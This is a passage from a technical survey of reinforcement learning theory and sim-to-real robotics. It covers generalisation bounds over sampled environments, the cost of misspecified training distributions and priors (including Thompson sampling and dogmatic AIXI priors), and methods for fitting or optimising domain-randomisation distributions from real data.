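The proof has two problems. First, its steps give a weaker bound than the one stated. It shows that the cost on any system is at most 48J° for K̃ and 6J° for K*, then applies Hoeffding's inequality to each controller. Adding the two errors gives about 76 J° √[ln(2/δ)/M], with J° outside the square root. This is larger than the stated bound once J° exceeds about 7, and J° is in the thousands for the pendulum in the experiments. Second, the proof treats K̃ as a fixed controller, although training chose it using the sample. Proving that the estimate is accurate for every controller in a fine grid would fix this second problem and keep the 1/√M rate, up to logarithms, but would add a term that grows with the number of gains.

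The bound is also very loose. With J° = 2 and 95% confidence, the stated formula requires about 30 million systems to reduce the sampling error to 0.1, even though under the similarity condition the best controller for any one system is almost optimal for all the others. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for this similarity because it depends on the size of the costs, not on how much they vary between systems.

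The pendulum experiments from the previous section are more informative because Fujinami and colleagues also estimated each trained controller's cost on the full distribution, using 100,000 draws. Controllers trained on more systems had a lower cost and were closer to the best controller for the full distribution.

### What pre-training can and can't do

Hoeffding's count assumes that the designer can calculate the return of every policy in every sampled environment. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*, study the case where the learner must discover the transition probabilities and rewards by acting. Their first algorithm, OMERM, repeats three steps:

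1. Estimate each sampled environment from past episodes, adding a bonus for actions tried only a few times.
2. Choose the policy with the highest average estimated return across the N environments.
3. Run that policy for one episode in each environment.

The algorithm returns one of the chosen policies at random. With probability at least 2/3, this policy's expected return in a new environment is within ε of the best that any single policy in the class can achieve. Repeated runs can raise that probability. The algorithm needs on the order of ln 𝒩/ε² sampled environments, where 𝒩 is the covering number, the smallest number of policies needed so that every policy in the class is close to one of them. For a smooth class with d parameters, ln 𝒩 is roughly proportional to d. With S states, A actions and T steps, the algorithm also needs on the order of S²AT²/ε² episodes in each environment, ignoring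 logarithms.

The guarantee bounds the amount of data needed but not the computation. For tabular policies, the second step is the multi-model planning problem, which is NP-hard. Ye and colleagues assume a planning routine that solves it.

More environments also can't make one policy suit all of them. Ye and colleagues prove that for some families, any single policy loses at least a constant amount on average compared with the best policy for each environment. To do better, the learner must adapt after deployment. Suppose it gets n episodes in the new environment, and let C be the smallest number of environments that together have probability at least 1 − 1/√n. Their second algorithm, PCE, collects a small set of policies during pre-training, so that at least one works well in almost every likely environment, and records the return each should achieve. After deployment it tries the policy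 with the highest recorded return and discards it if the actual returns don't match. Its total regret is of order

√(Cn) log n + C,

compared with about √(SATn) for learning from scratch. With 10 environments, 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, the factor under the square root falls from 20,000 to at most 10. Pre-training isn't cheap, though, since it needs on the order of Cn sampled environments, or about 10,000 for 1,000 episodes of deployment.

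This advantage can fade as the learner collects data about its environment, because the information in the distribution is fixed. Ye and colleagues construct a family in which even exact knowledge of the distribution reduces regret by at most a factor of 16 as n tends to infinity, and they conjecture that the true factor is close to 1. Their theorem allows the learner without the distribution to use an algorithm designed for that family, so it limits the value of knowing how likely each environment is, but not of knowing which environments are possible.

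### Recorded data from several environments

Sometimes the learner can't act and has only recorded episodes. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that each episode must then be labeled with the environment it came from. Without labels, a memoryless learner can't distinguish the data from episodes of a single environment that is a weighted average of the real ones, with weights that depend on how often the people collecting the data took each action.

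For example, suppose action a yields a reward of 1 in E1 and 0 in E2, action b yields 0.6 in both, and the environments are equally likely. If experts took action a in 90% of episodes in E1 and 10% in E2, action a would average 0.9 in the merged data because the experts' choices overweighted E1. The learner would then choose action a over action b, even though action a's true average is 0.5. Averaging the two environments with their true weights would have led to the right choice here, because the environments differ only in rewards.

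Wang and colleagues' method, pessimistic empirical risk minimisation (PERM), keeps the environments separate. For each one, it estimates a policy's return and subtracts an allowance Γ for actions that the data cover poorly. It then picks the policy with the highest average of these cautious estimates. With probability at least 1 − δ, its loss against the best shared policy is at most

7 √[2 ln(6𝒩/δ)/N] + (2/N) Σ_i Σ_t E_i[Γ_{i,t}(s_t, a_t)],

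where E_i averages over episodes of the best shared policy in environment i. The first term comes from having only N environments, and longer recordings can't reduce it. The second comes from gaps in the recordings, and it is small if they cover what the best shared policy would do, even if they miss everything else. The first term appears to assume a total return of at most 1. If each of T steps can pay up to 1, it should be T times larger.

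The constants are again large. With 𝒩 = 1,000,000, PERM's formula requires about 730,000 environments to reduce the first term to 0.05 with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality gives about 14,000 environments for a million policies and the same loss, if the returns in the sampled environments are known exactly.

PERM has to evaluate every candidate policy on all N environments. A second method, PPPO, goes through the environments one at a time, shifting probability at each one towards actions whose cautious estimates are high, and then returns one of the N resulting policies at random. The first term of its guarantee is of order T√(ln A/N), which doesn't depend on the covering number, but the guarantee holds only with probability 2/3.

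### Experiments that vary the number of environments

Most of the recent experiments train language models to solve problems or use software tools. An environment might be a code repository, a simulated app or a generator of puzzles.

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, come closest to the setting of the theorems. They built 400 puzzle generators, set aside 50 at random for testing, and trained on nested collections of up to 256 of the others. Larger collections consistently improved results on the 50 test generators. Since the split was random, the training and test environments came from the same pool, as the theorems require. However, the puzzles got harder as the model improved, so the distribution within each environment wasn't fixed.

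In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% to 38.5% as the number of training environments increased from 0 to 1,978. The gains were large up to 500 environments and smaller after that. The tests were separate benchmarks rather than further draws from the training pool, so the scores don't measure the generalisation gap as defined here. *EnvFactory* (2026) compared 50, 75 and 85 environments and also reports diminishing returns. But its first increase added 25 environments and its second only 10, so we would expect a smaller second gain even if each added environment helped equally.

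More environments often mean more training data as well. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two by holding the number of updates and the amount of experience nearly constant while they varied the number of environments or tasks. They measured the loss −ln(success rate) and fitted a curve of the form aD^(−α) + b, where D is the quantity they varied. For an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and code, the results were:

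| Quantity varied | Exponent α | Reduction in aD^(−α) per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% |
| Attempts at each task in each environment | 0.11 | 7% |

The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, training algorithm and subject tested. Adding tasks had almost no effect when there were few environments.

He et al. counted two environments as different if, for instance, their tools or answer-checking rules differed. All the environments in the table were variants of a single Python server. In their software-engineering experiments, 128 environments came from only 11 code repositories. Measured separately, the exponent was 0.44 for new repositories, apps or websites, and 0.28 for new variants of existing ones. Applying Hoeffding's inequality with a sample size of 128 assumes that the environments are independent draws, but if the policy has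 to work in new repositories, the effective sample size may be closer to 11.

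## What does an inaccurate distribution cost?

Drawing more environments reduces sampling error, but it doesn't correct the error from using the wrong distribution. A designer might train a warehouse robot on one customer's layouts and sell it to another customer, or guess the friction of a floor that nobody has measured. Training then finds a good policy for an objective that weights the environments incorrectly.

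### The total-variation bound

Let w be the true weights and w′ the weights used in training. For any fixed policy π, the error in its score is

J_w(π) − J_w′(π) = Σ_m (w_m − w′_m) J_m(π).

The total variation distance TV(w, w′) is the total probability that moves between environments when the distribution changes from w′ to w. If the policy's return varies by at most B across the environments, its score changes by at most B · TV(w, w′).

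Now let π′ be the best policy for w′ and π* the best policy for w. As in the earlier formula for the three errors, the error in the score counts once for each policy, so

J_w(π*) − J_w(π′) ≤ 2B · TV(w, w′).

In the example with policies A, B and C, suppose the designer believes that E1 has probability 0.7 when the true probability is 0.4. At 0.7, A's expected return is 7 and C's is 5.7, so the designer chooses A. At 0.4, A's expected return is 4 and C's is 5.4, so the loss from choosing A is 1.4. The total variation distance is 0.3 and A's return varies by 10, so the bound on the loss is 2 × 10 × 0.3 = 6.

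The bound is loose here because C's return hardly varies between the environments. A tighter calculation uses C's lead over A, which is −4 in E1 and 5 in E2, a difference of 9. Moving 0.3 of the probability from E1 to E2 raises the expected lead by 0.3 × 9 = 2.7, from −1.3 to 1.4. But the factor of 2 is sometimes necessary. Suppose two policies each earn B in one environment and 0 in the other, the first in E1 and the second in E2. They tie at w = 0.5, but a designer who believes w = 0.5 and chooses the first policy loses 2εB if the true weight on E1 is 0.5 − ε.

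A wrong distribution can also cause no loss. C is the best policy for every w between 1/3 and 5/9, so a designer who believes 0.55 when the truth is 0.35 still chooses correctly, although the bound allows a loss of 4. More generally, a policy that beats every alternative by at least 2B · TV(w, w′) under the believed weights is also best under the true ones. Near a threshold, a tiny error can change the choice, but the loss is also tiny. A designer who believes 0.56 when the truth is 0.55 chooses A instead of C and loses 0.05.

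The bound is also loose for the two friction ranges from earlier, 0.50 to 0.60 in training and 0.61 to 0.71 on the real floors. These ranges don't overlap, so the total variation distance is 1. Suppose that any policy's return changes by at most 10 per unit of friction. Returns then vary by at most 2.1 between friction 0.50 and 0.71, so the bound is 4.2. Matching each training floor with the real floor whose friction is 0.11 higher gives a tighter bound. A policy's average return differs by at most 1.1 between the training floors and the real ones, so the loss is at most 2.2. Matching also helps with a single real robot, which is at total variation distance 1 from every continuous training distribution.

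### Thompson sampling with a wrong prior

The bound also applies to a policy with memory, if it is the best policy for the weights it was given. Many practical algorithms use their prior more simply. Thompson sampling, for example, keeps a belief over the possible environments. At each step it draws one environment at random from that belief, takes the action that would be best there, and updates the belief with the result.

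Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, studied this algorithm mainly on bandits. A bandit is an environment with a single state, in which each action, or "arm", has a fixed average reward that the policy has to discover. Let b be the largest difference between the average rewards of any two arms in the same environment, and let ε be the total variation distance between the true prior and the wrong one. Over H steps, the expected rewards of Thompson sampling with the two priors differ by at most

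2H² · b · ε.

The proof imagines running the algorithm with each prior in the same environment:

1. At any step, the two beliefs are on average at most 2ε apart. A single surprising history can push them much further apart. For example, if the priors on E2 are 0.01 and 0.001, evidence that is 100 times likelier in E2 raises them to about 0.50 and 0.09. But such histories are rare enough to keep the average below 2ε.
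2. Thompson sampling acts on one draw from its belief, so we can pair the random draws in such a way that the two runs choose different actions with probability at most 2ε per step.
3. Over H steps, the probability that the runs ever separate is at most 2Hε.
4. Once they separate, the difference in reward is at most b per step, or Hb in total. Multiplying by 2Hε gives the bound.

No policy can lose more than Hb, so the theorem is informative only if ε is below 1/(2H). With b = 1, the numbers are:

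| | H = 10 | H = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible loss | 10 | 100 |
| Thompson sampling bound at ε = 0.01 | 2 | 200 |
| Thompson sampling bound is informative if | ε < 0.05 | ε < 0.005 |
| Bayes-optimal bound at ε = 0.01 | 0.2 | 2 |

The last row uses the basic bound. In any one environment, the difference between two policies' returns lies between −Hb and Hb, so its spread is at most 2Hb. An exactly Bayes-optimal policy therefore loses at most 2Hbε, a bound that grows linearly with H.

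### Why Thompson sampling can lose more

Simchowitz and colleagues show that the H² can't be avoided in general. Their example has very many ordinary arms, one of which pays almost 1 while the others pay almost nothing. It also has a special arm, which pays 1 with probability ε and otherwise pays a tiny amount that encodes which ordinary arm is the good one. The wrong prior leaves out the possibility that the special arm pays 1.

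With the wrong prior, Thompson sampling never tries the special arm, because that arm is not the best in any environment that prior includes. It searches the ordinary arms one by one and probably never finds the good one. With the correct prior, it tries the special arm with probability ε at each step, and after that it earns almost 1 per step. Summed over the steps, this gives the correct prior an advantage of about εH²/2. For H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the advantage is about 5, and the upper bound is 20.

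A Bayes-optimal policy would pull the special arm first under either prior, since one wasted step reveals where to find the reward. The wrong prior can reduce the policy's return only in the rare case where the special arm gives a reward of 1, an outcome to which that prior assigns zero probability. Even if the policy then received no further reward, the average loss would be at most εH, or 0.1 in this example.

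Thompson sampling doesn't maximise the weighted objective under either prior, so the argument behind the basic bound doesn't apply to it. A wrong prior can even help. If the special arm never gives a reward of 1 but the prior assigns some probability to it doing so, Thompson sampling will sometimes try that arm and discover the good one, which it would never do with the correct prior.

The theorem also covers algorithms that base each action on n draws from the belief, with an extra factor of n, and it extends to POMDPs. It doesn't cover every Bayesian algorithm. For example, a rule that always pulls a particular arm if there is any chance that it is the best could change its behaviour completely after an arbitrarily small change in the prior.

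One of the paper's experiments had 20 arms, 16 possible environments and only 10 steps. The true prior gave four of the environments 90% of the probability, whereas the wrong prior weighted all 16 equally. The distance between the priors is 0.65, so the theorem's bound on the loss is 130b, 13 times the largest possible loss. Four of the arms gave little reward but identified the environment, and Thompson sampling never tried them with either prior. Knowledge gradient, an algorithm that looks one step ahead, started with one of these arms under both priors. With the correct prior, it did much better than every version of Thompson sampling. Correcting the prior therefore couldn't make up for Thompson sampling's failure to try the arms that identified the environment.

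Errors in the correlations between arms can matter, as can errors in their averages. In another experiment, six arms were split into two groups of three, with strongly correlated rewards within each group. Thompson sampling did much worse in the end when it estimated the prior averages but treated the arms as independent than when it also estimated the correlations.

### Wrong weights and missing environments

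If training leaves out an environment that has probability 0.05 and rescales the other weights, the total variation distance is 0.05, so the average loss is at most 0.1B. That may be acceptable for a large fleet, but the weighted training objective doesn't limit how badly the policy does in the missing environment.

A policy with memory can also correct a weight that is too small, but not a weight of zero. Suppose the real environment has a weight of 0.001, and each observation is twice as likely there as in the alternatives. Ten observations bring the odds to about even, and ten more raise them to about 1,000 to 1. If the weight is zero, Bayes' rule never raises it. If the policy then observes something impossible in every environment with a positive weight, the rule divides zero by zero and leaves the belief undefined. A memoryless policy can't correct either mistake, because it uses the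 same mapping from observations to actions for the whole episode.

The overview *Physical AI* (2026) points out that, with continuous parameters, a training range that includes the true value is of little use if almost no probability lies near that value. This can easily happen when many parameters vary. If a useful environment must lie in the right tenth of the range for each of six independent parameters, only one draw in a million is useful. The same problem weakens Chen and colleagues' guarantee for infinite families.

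### When a policy recovers from a bad prior

*Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) gives conditions under which a Bayes-optimal policy eventually does well despite inaccurate weights. If a reference policy's weighted average regret across the environments is Δ, then, as in Chen and colleagues' proof, the Bayes-optimal policy's regret in an environment with weight w_m is at most Δ/w_m.

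If some reference policy's regret per step tends to zero in every environment, then the Bayes-optimal policy's regret per step also tends to zero in every environment with positive weight, whatever the weights are. Such a reference policy exists, for example, for a countable family of ergodic MDPs, in which at least one policy keeps returning to every state. The reference policy can act at random for a while, estimate the transition probabilities, and then follow the best policy for its estimates.

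For a finite family of ergodic MDPs, Hutter shows that the regret per step shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/3), where T is the number of steps. The weight that the assumed distribution gives the real environment changes this bound only by a constant factor, but a small weight can still cause a long delay. If the weight is ten times smaller, the bound is roughly ten times larger and takes about 1,000 times as many steps to fall to the same level.

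Positive weight isn't sufficient if mistakes are irreversible. In the earlier example with M doors, no policy can be sure of choosing the right door, so there is no suitable reference policy. Discounting can also prevent recovery. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, and a risky action gives 1 in E1 and 0 in E2. Trying the risky action once reveals the environment. Over T undiscounted steps, the try is worthwhile when the weight on E1 exceeds 1/(T + 1), so a weight of 0.005 is enough if T is at least 200. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the weight must exceed about 0.0099, however long the episode lasts. At 0.005, the policy always chooses the safe action, which gives no information, so its belief never changes.

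*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) turns this difficulty into a general theorem about AIXI, a theoretical agent that is Bayes-optimal for a prior over all computable environments. The construction starts with any prior that gives every environment positive weight and any computable policy π that we want the agent to follow. It then adds an environment that produces the same observations and rewards as the original mixture while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever after the agent first departs from π.

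Suppose the added environment has a weight of 1/(1 + ε), for some small ε, and the original mixture has the rest. For ε = 0.05, the weights are about 95% and 5%. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and we measure future value on the same scale, the expected value of departing from π is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than 0.05. The agent therefore follows π as long as it expects a value above 0.05 from doing so. Following π never changes the weights, because both parts of the prior make identical predictions until the agent departs from π.

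Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. It can keep the agent on any bandit arm with a positive average reward, even if another arm has a much higher one. The prior still gives every environment positive weight, so positive weight alone doesn't guarantee that the agent will recover. The theorem doesn't contradict Hutter's earlier result, because the class of all computable environments includes irreversible traps and has no suitable reference policy. In ergodic MDPs, a Bayes-optimal policy recovers if it plans over a horizon that keeps growing. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a later version of the theorem, which constructs the same kind of prior by adding, for each environment, a much more likely copy that punishes departures from a given policy.

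Additional exploration can reduce the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, which sometimes acts as if the true environment were one to which it assigns a low probability. So although Thompson sampling can be more sensitive to its prior over a short episode, it may recover better over a long one. But exploration is risky when mistakes are permanent. Leike and Hutter note that one algorithm with a long-run guarantee has to take actions to which it assigns a high probability of being extremely harmful or dangerous.

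### Changing the randomisation range on robots

Experiments with robots mostly compare training ranges without measuring how far each is from the true distribution. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) trained walking policies with three sets of ranges and measured how closely they followed commands for forward speed:

| Training ranges | Tracking error in m/s |
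|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.345 |
| Reference | 0.201 |
| Wide | 0.265 |

The error was 71% higher with the narrow ranges than with the reference ranges, and 32% higher with the wide ones. The errors in sideways speed and turning hardly changed, so the effect of a poor distribution depended on what the robot had to do. The paper describes the reference ranges as an optimal balance, but they had already been adjusted for this trade-off, and three settings are too few to locate an optimum.

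Another robot, described in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), gained little from randomisation. Varying the actuator gains did not clearly improve real-world success, although this was an informal observation. In simulation, policies trained with and without domain randomisation performed about equally well. Giving the robot random velocities at the start of training episodes did, however, help it discover stable forward motion almost immediately.

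The researchers on the bicycle project also found that their sampling method distorted the friction distribution. Static friction shouldn't be lower than dynamic friction, and enforcing this rule made values pile up at the boundary. If a program drew both coefficients uniformly from the same range and raised the static one whenever it was too low, the two would be equal in half of all draws. The researchers switched to drawing dynamic friction first and then drawing static friction from the values still allowed.

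Widening the training range isn't a general substitute for measuring the system. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) compared the two approaches, using a second simulator as reality, and found that even a range containing the true parameters did not replace measuring them. The setup favoured measurement, however, because the fitted model used the same equations as the simulated reality and the only error was sensor noise, which averaged out. According to the paper, broader randomisation should be more useful for effects in real systems that no choice of mass and length can reproduce, such as backlash, delays and unmodelled friction.

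Designers can vary a parameter moderately around a well-chosen value, which *Physical AI* says often works better than a single estimate. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends testing the policy both on the nominal robot and on parameter settings not used in training. It adds that randomisation can help when the real system lies within or near the training variations, but doesn't guarantee robustness to arbitrary conditions.

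### When the training curriculum changes the distribution

A designer who knows the right distribution can still train on the wrong one. Many training programs use a curriculum, which chooses environments by how much the policy can learn from them. In *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) study what happens when those choices change the distribution of something the policy can't observe.

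In one of their tasks, the policy walks through up to eight rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana. Only one is correct, and nothing in the rooms shows which. The apple is correct with probability 0.7 and gives a reward of 3, while the banana is correct with probability 0.3 and gives a reward of 10. Always choosing the banana therefore averages 3.0, and always choosing the apple averages 2.1. But if a curriculum made the apple correct in 80% of training episodes, the apple would average 2.4 in training and the banana 2.0. The policy would then learn to choose the apple, and in deployment it would average 0.9 less than if it had learned to choose the banana.

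The number of rooms is different, because the policy can see where it is. If the history fully reveals a parameter, the best action after that history doesn't depend on how often each value occurred in training. The curriculum must still include every value that occurs in deployment. Jiang and colleagues therefore let the curriculum choose the room layouts but drew the correct fruit from the true distribution. Their policies solved more complicated layouts than policies trained by ordinary domain randomisation, which reached a return of only about 1.0. The unrestricted curriculum did worst, because it kept changing which fruit was usually correct.

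This simple correction is less suitable when the hidden parameter affects the whole episode. For example, a self-driving car can't see black ice, and ice is rare, so sampling roads from the true distribution gives the car little practice on it. With importance sampling, an older correction, the curriculum could include more icy episodes and give each one less weight in the average. If icy roads have probability 0.01 but make up half the training episodes, each icy episode gets a weight of 0.02. This restores the original objective, but the icy episodes again contribute little to the average.

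Jiang and colleagues propose a method called SAMPLR, which corrects the outcomes instead of the weights:

1. The curriculum chooses a road, which may have more ice than usual, and the car drives on it.
2. At each step, the algorithm uses the true distribution and the car's history to calculate how likely ice is on each part of the road.
3. A copy of the simulator starts from the car's current physical state, redraws the ice with those probabilities, and applies the car's action.
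4. The policy learns from the reward and next state in the copy.

The curriculum still determines which situations the car experiences, but the outcomes of its actions in the training data follow the true distribution. If a policy can choose its action separately for every history, practising one situation more often doesn't change the best action in another. A small network may have to compromise between situations, so how often each one appears in training can still affect what it learns to do.

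The driving experiment gave each track its own probability of ice per tile, with an average of about 6%. The table shows mean returns over ten training runs, tested on longer and more complex tracks than those used in training:

| Ice in the test | Domain randomisation | Unrestricted curriculum | Curriculum with true ice distribution | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
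| 20% of tiles | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% of tiles | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% of tiles | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% of tiles | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

Under the true distribution, the unrestricted curriculum scored about 12% lower than the curriculum with the correct ice probabilities. It showed the car too little ice because it favoured tracks where the policy's estimated regret was high, and the policy can miss more reward on tracks without ice.

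SAMPLR's advantage was clearest on tracks with at least 40% ice, which make up only about one in 2,100 tracks under the true distribution. It did not lose return in ordinary conditions. However, the experiment used a perfect copy of the simulator and exact ice probabilities. If those probabilities were only estimated, SAMPLR would train the policy for the estimated distribution, and any error in the estimate could again lead to the wrong policy.

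## Can data from the real environments correct the distribution?

A designer who can run or record the real system can use that data to choose the training distribution. Let φ be the numbers that define the distribution, such as the mean and spread of each friction coefficient. The problem then has two levels:

max_φ J_real(θ*(φ)), where θ*(φ) maximises E_{ξ∼p_φ}[J(θ, ξ)].

The inner level is ordinary training on a known distribution, with the convergence limits described earlier. The outer level searches for the distribution whose trained policy gets the highest return on the real system. This search is hard to do directly, because evaluating a single φ requires training a policy and then running it on the real system. Many methods therefore use an outer objective that is easier to evaluate. Some choose the parameters that best reproduce real trajectories, and others compute a posterior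 over the parameters.

### Fitting real trajectories

The pendulum study *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* fits trajectories in three steps:

1. Apply random torques to the "real" pendulum for n rollouts and record its angular velocity, with sensor noise.
2. Search a 61 × 61 grid of masses and lengths for the pair that best predicts each next velocity.
3. Train a policy in simulation at that pair, or on a band around it.

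The true mass and length were 2.0 and 1.5, and the initial guess was 1.0 for both. Policies trained at the estimate, with no randomisation, had these mean returns:

| Rollouts used for fitting | 0 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | −771 | about −420 | −344 | −337 |

Once any data were available, randomising around the estimate lowered the return, by 18 to 35 with a band of ±20% and by 165 to 198 with a band of ±50%. The parameter estimates stayed poor even after 50 rollouts, when they were 0.64 from the truth on average, compared with 1.12 for the initial guess, so the policy improved much more than the estimates did.

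A fit can also produce a distribution instead of a single estimate. Muratore and colleagues point out that system identification can supply the covariance of the estimated parameters, which defines a normal distribution to train on. Fickinger and colleagues fit the distribution directly. From recorded transitions (s_i, a_i, s′_i), their method chooses the mean μ and covariance Σ that maximise

Σ_i ln E_{ξ∼N(μ,Σ)}[P_ξ(s′_i | s_i, a_i)],

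where the outer Σ_i is a sum over transitions. It then trains a policy on the fitted distribution. The data can come from any earlier controller, so the method needs no new runs on the robot.

Fickinger and colleagues prove that, as the data grow, μ converges to the real system's parameters and Σ converges to zero, so with enough data the method stops randomising and trains on a single environment. The proof assumes that the real system belongs to the simulated family, that the parameters lie within known bounds, and that every recorded transition has a probability density above some fixed positive number under every candidate distribution. The convergence theorems don't establish how many transitions are enough.

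The proof also requires identifiability, meaning that only the true parameters with zero spread reproduce the real transition probabilities. This can fail in very simple problems. Suppose ξ is the probability that a step succeeds, and the real value is 0.7. Any distribution symmetric about 0.7 also predicts success 70% of the time, so they all have the same likelihood and the data never determine the spread. This happens because the objective averages over ξ separately for each transition and does not use the fact that the same ξ produced them all.

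### A posterior over the physical parameters

Bayes' rule keeps that information, because it scores each ξ on the whole recording. For a complicated simulator, the difficulty is calculating the probability of a recording. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a review, explains that this would require integrating over every trajectory the simulator could produce. Recent work instead trains a neural network that takes a recording and outputs a posterior distribution. *Posterior-driven Heuristic Support Adaptation in a Probabilistic Treatment of Real2Sim2Real* (2025) uses this approach for a robot that handles rope-like objects with the help of a camera:

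1. Train a first policy in simulation on a wide prior.
2. Run it once on the real system and record what happens.
3. Simulate many parameter settings and train the network to infer the parameters from the recordings.
4. Give the network the real recording, draw new settings from the resulting posterior, and repeat the simulation and training to refine it.
5. Retrain the policy on the final posterior and run it on the real system.

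The method needs only one real rollout before retraining, but many simulated ones.

Different parameters can produce the same trajectory, and *The Reality Gap in Robotics* warns that the posterior may then have many separate peaks. A pendulum gives a simple example of parameters that the data can't determine. Its angular acceleration is

(g/ℓ) sin φ + u/(mℓ²),

where φ is now the angle from upright, g is gravity and u is the motor torque. If the motor is off, the mass has no effect, so a recording of the pendulum swinging freely fits every mass equally well. The posterior for the mass then equals the prior if the prior treats mass and length as independent, and training continues to cover all plausible masses. A single best-fitting estimate would choose one of them arbitrarily. That would do no harm if the motor stayed off, but any useful policy will turn it on.

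More data from the same policy would not help, because a policy collects data only in the states it visits. A cautious walking policy may never reach the speeds at which the simulator is wrong. If the simulator wrongly predicts a fall at those speeds, retraining keeps the policy cautious and the error remains. One remedy is to choose motions that provide more information about the simulator's parameters. *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025) first fits the parameters to data from existing policies, then searches for commands with high Fisher information, a measure of how precisely the data determine the parameters. On the four-legged Unitree Go2 and the humanoid G1, it reports better tracking and task performance than domain randomisation and other identification methods.

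### Searching for the highest real return

A simulator that leaves out some of the physics may train a better policy with the wrong parameters than with the right ones. Suppose the policy is a single number k, the force of a push. In a simulator with friction ξ, the return is −(k − ξ)², so training gives k = ξ. The measured friction is 1, but the real robot has some play in its gears that the simulator leaves out, and its return is −(k − 1.3)². Training with the measured friction therefore gives a real return of −0.09, while training with the friction set to 1.3 gives a real return of 0, the highest possible.

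Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, gave an early demonstration of searching for such parameters directly. They optimised the mean and variance of every mass and damping coefficient and of gravity, using the cross-entropy method for the outer search. In its usual form, this method works as follows:

1. Draw several candidate settings of φ from a search distribution.
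2. Train a policy on each candidate's environments.
3. Measure each policy's return on the real system.
4. Move the search distribution towards the candidates with the highest returns, and repeat.

The "real" system was a second simulator. Over five random seeds, the optimised distribution raised the return by an average of 102% for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and 80% for the two-legged Walker. The smallest gains were 28% and 19%, respectively. The baseline was a default distribution with a variance of 1 for every parameter, so the gain over carefully chosen ranges could be smaller. The search also needs far more real data than fitting does. Testing 20 candidates in each of 10 rounds, with 5 episodes per policy, would take 1,000 real episodes.

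The search may not find the best distribution. In the earlier example with policies A, B and C, training selects B at low weights on E1, C at intermediate weights and A at high ones. Suppose the real system is neither E1 nor E2, and that A earns 7 there, B earns 8 and C earns 3. A search that starts at a weight of 0.7 begins with A. Small changes to the weight still give A, and a slightly larger decrease gives C, which is worse. A local search therefore stays with A, even though B is better.

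Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality*, replace the random search with a gradient. If g(θ, ξ) is the gradient of the simulated return with respect to the policy, a trained policy satisfies g = 0. Differentiating this condition shows how the policy changes with the simulator:

dθ/dξ = −(∂g/∂θ)⁻¹ ∂g/∂ξ.

Multiplying this derivative by the gradient of the real return with respect to the policy gives the direction in which to change the simulator. In the push example, g = −2(k − ξ), so dk/dξ = 1. At k = 1, the real return increases with k at a rate of 0.6, so the method raises the simulated friction.

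Anand and colleagues analyse convergence when the simulator and policy change together, and show that the policy needn't finish training between simulator updates if it changes on a faster timescale than the simulator. The method estimates the real gradient from transitions collected on the real system. It assumes that training has reached an isolated stationary point where ∂g/∂θ is invertible, and that the policy changes smoothly with the simulator. The jumps between A, B and C violate this last condition. The tests used only simple simulated examples. The best simulator parameters generally aren't unique. When several choices give equal real returns, Anand and colleagues suggest using the one that predicts the real system most accurately.

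Another early method adjusted the distribution without any real data. Mozifian, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies*, started with a wide prior p that included impossible robots, and trained a policy that receives the environment's parameters as an input. While training the policy, they adjusted the distribution p_φ to maximise

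E_{ξ∼p}[J(θ, ξ) ln p_φ(ξ)] − α KL(p‖p_φ).

For a fixed policy, a fully flexible p_φ would weight each environment in proportion to p(ξ)[J(θ, ξ) + α], as long as the bracket is always positive. For example, if α is 5 and two environments that are equally likely under the prior have returns of 10 and 0, their weights become 3/4 and 1/4.

For Hopper, the prior allowed torso sizes between −0.1 and 0.2, and the learned range, averaged over seven runs, was about 0.001 to 0.093. The method thus excluded negative sizes and sizes that made the task too difficult. However, it can't identify which of the remaining robots is the real one. When Mozifian and colleagues updated a discrete distribution using only samples drawn from it, the distribution collapsed onto a few environments because those samples no longer provided evidence about the environments it had made unlikely.

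### Ten demonstrations on a real robot

Ma, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Active Generative Simulation*, optimised a training distribution for a real robot arm with only ten human demonstrations per task. The inner level is imitation learning instead of reinforcement learning, but the outer level is the same kind of problem. To avoid testing every candidate on the robot, they set aside some of the real demonstrations and used the policy's prediction error on them as a substitute for its success rate. Their method, MetaGenSim, has four steps:

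1. Generate simulated demonstrations with parameters drawn uniformly from the allowed ranges.
2. Train a "rater" network that gives more weight to simulated examples that reduce the error on the held-out real demonstrations. Its gradient passes back through several updates of the policy.
3. Average the ratings over each demonstration, and build a distribution that favours highly rated parameters.
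4. Generate new demonstrations from this distribution and train the final policy on them together with the real ones.

The parameters were the type of task, the camera's angle, the colour of the table and the positions of the objects. Ma and colleagues ran 20 trials of each task, with the following numbers of complete successes:

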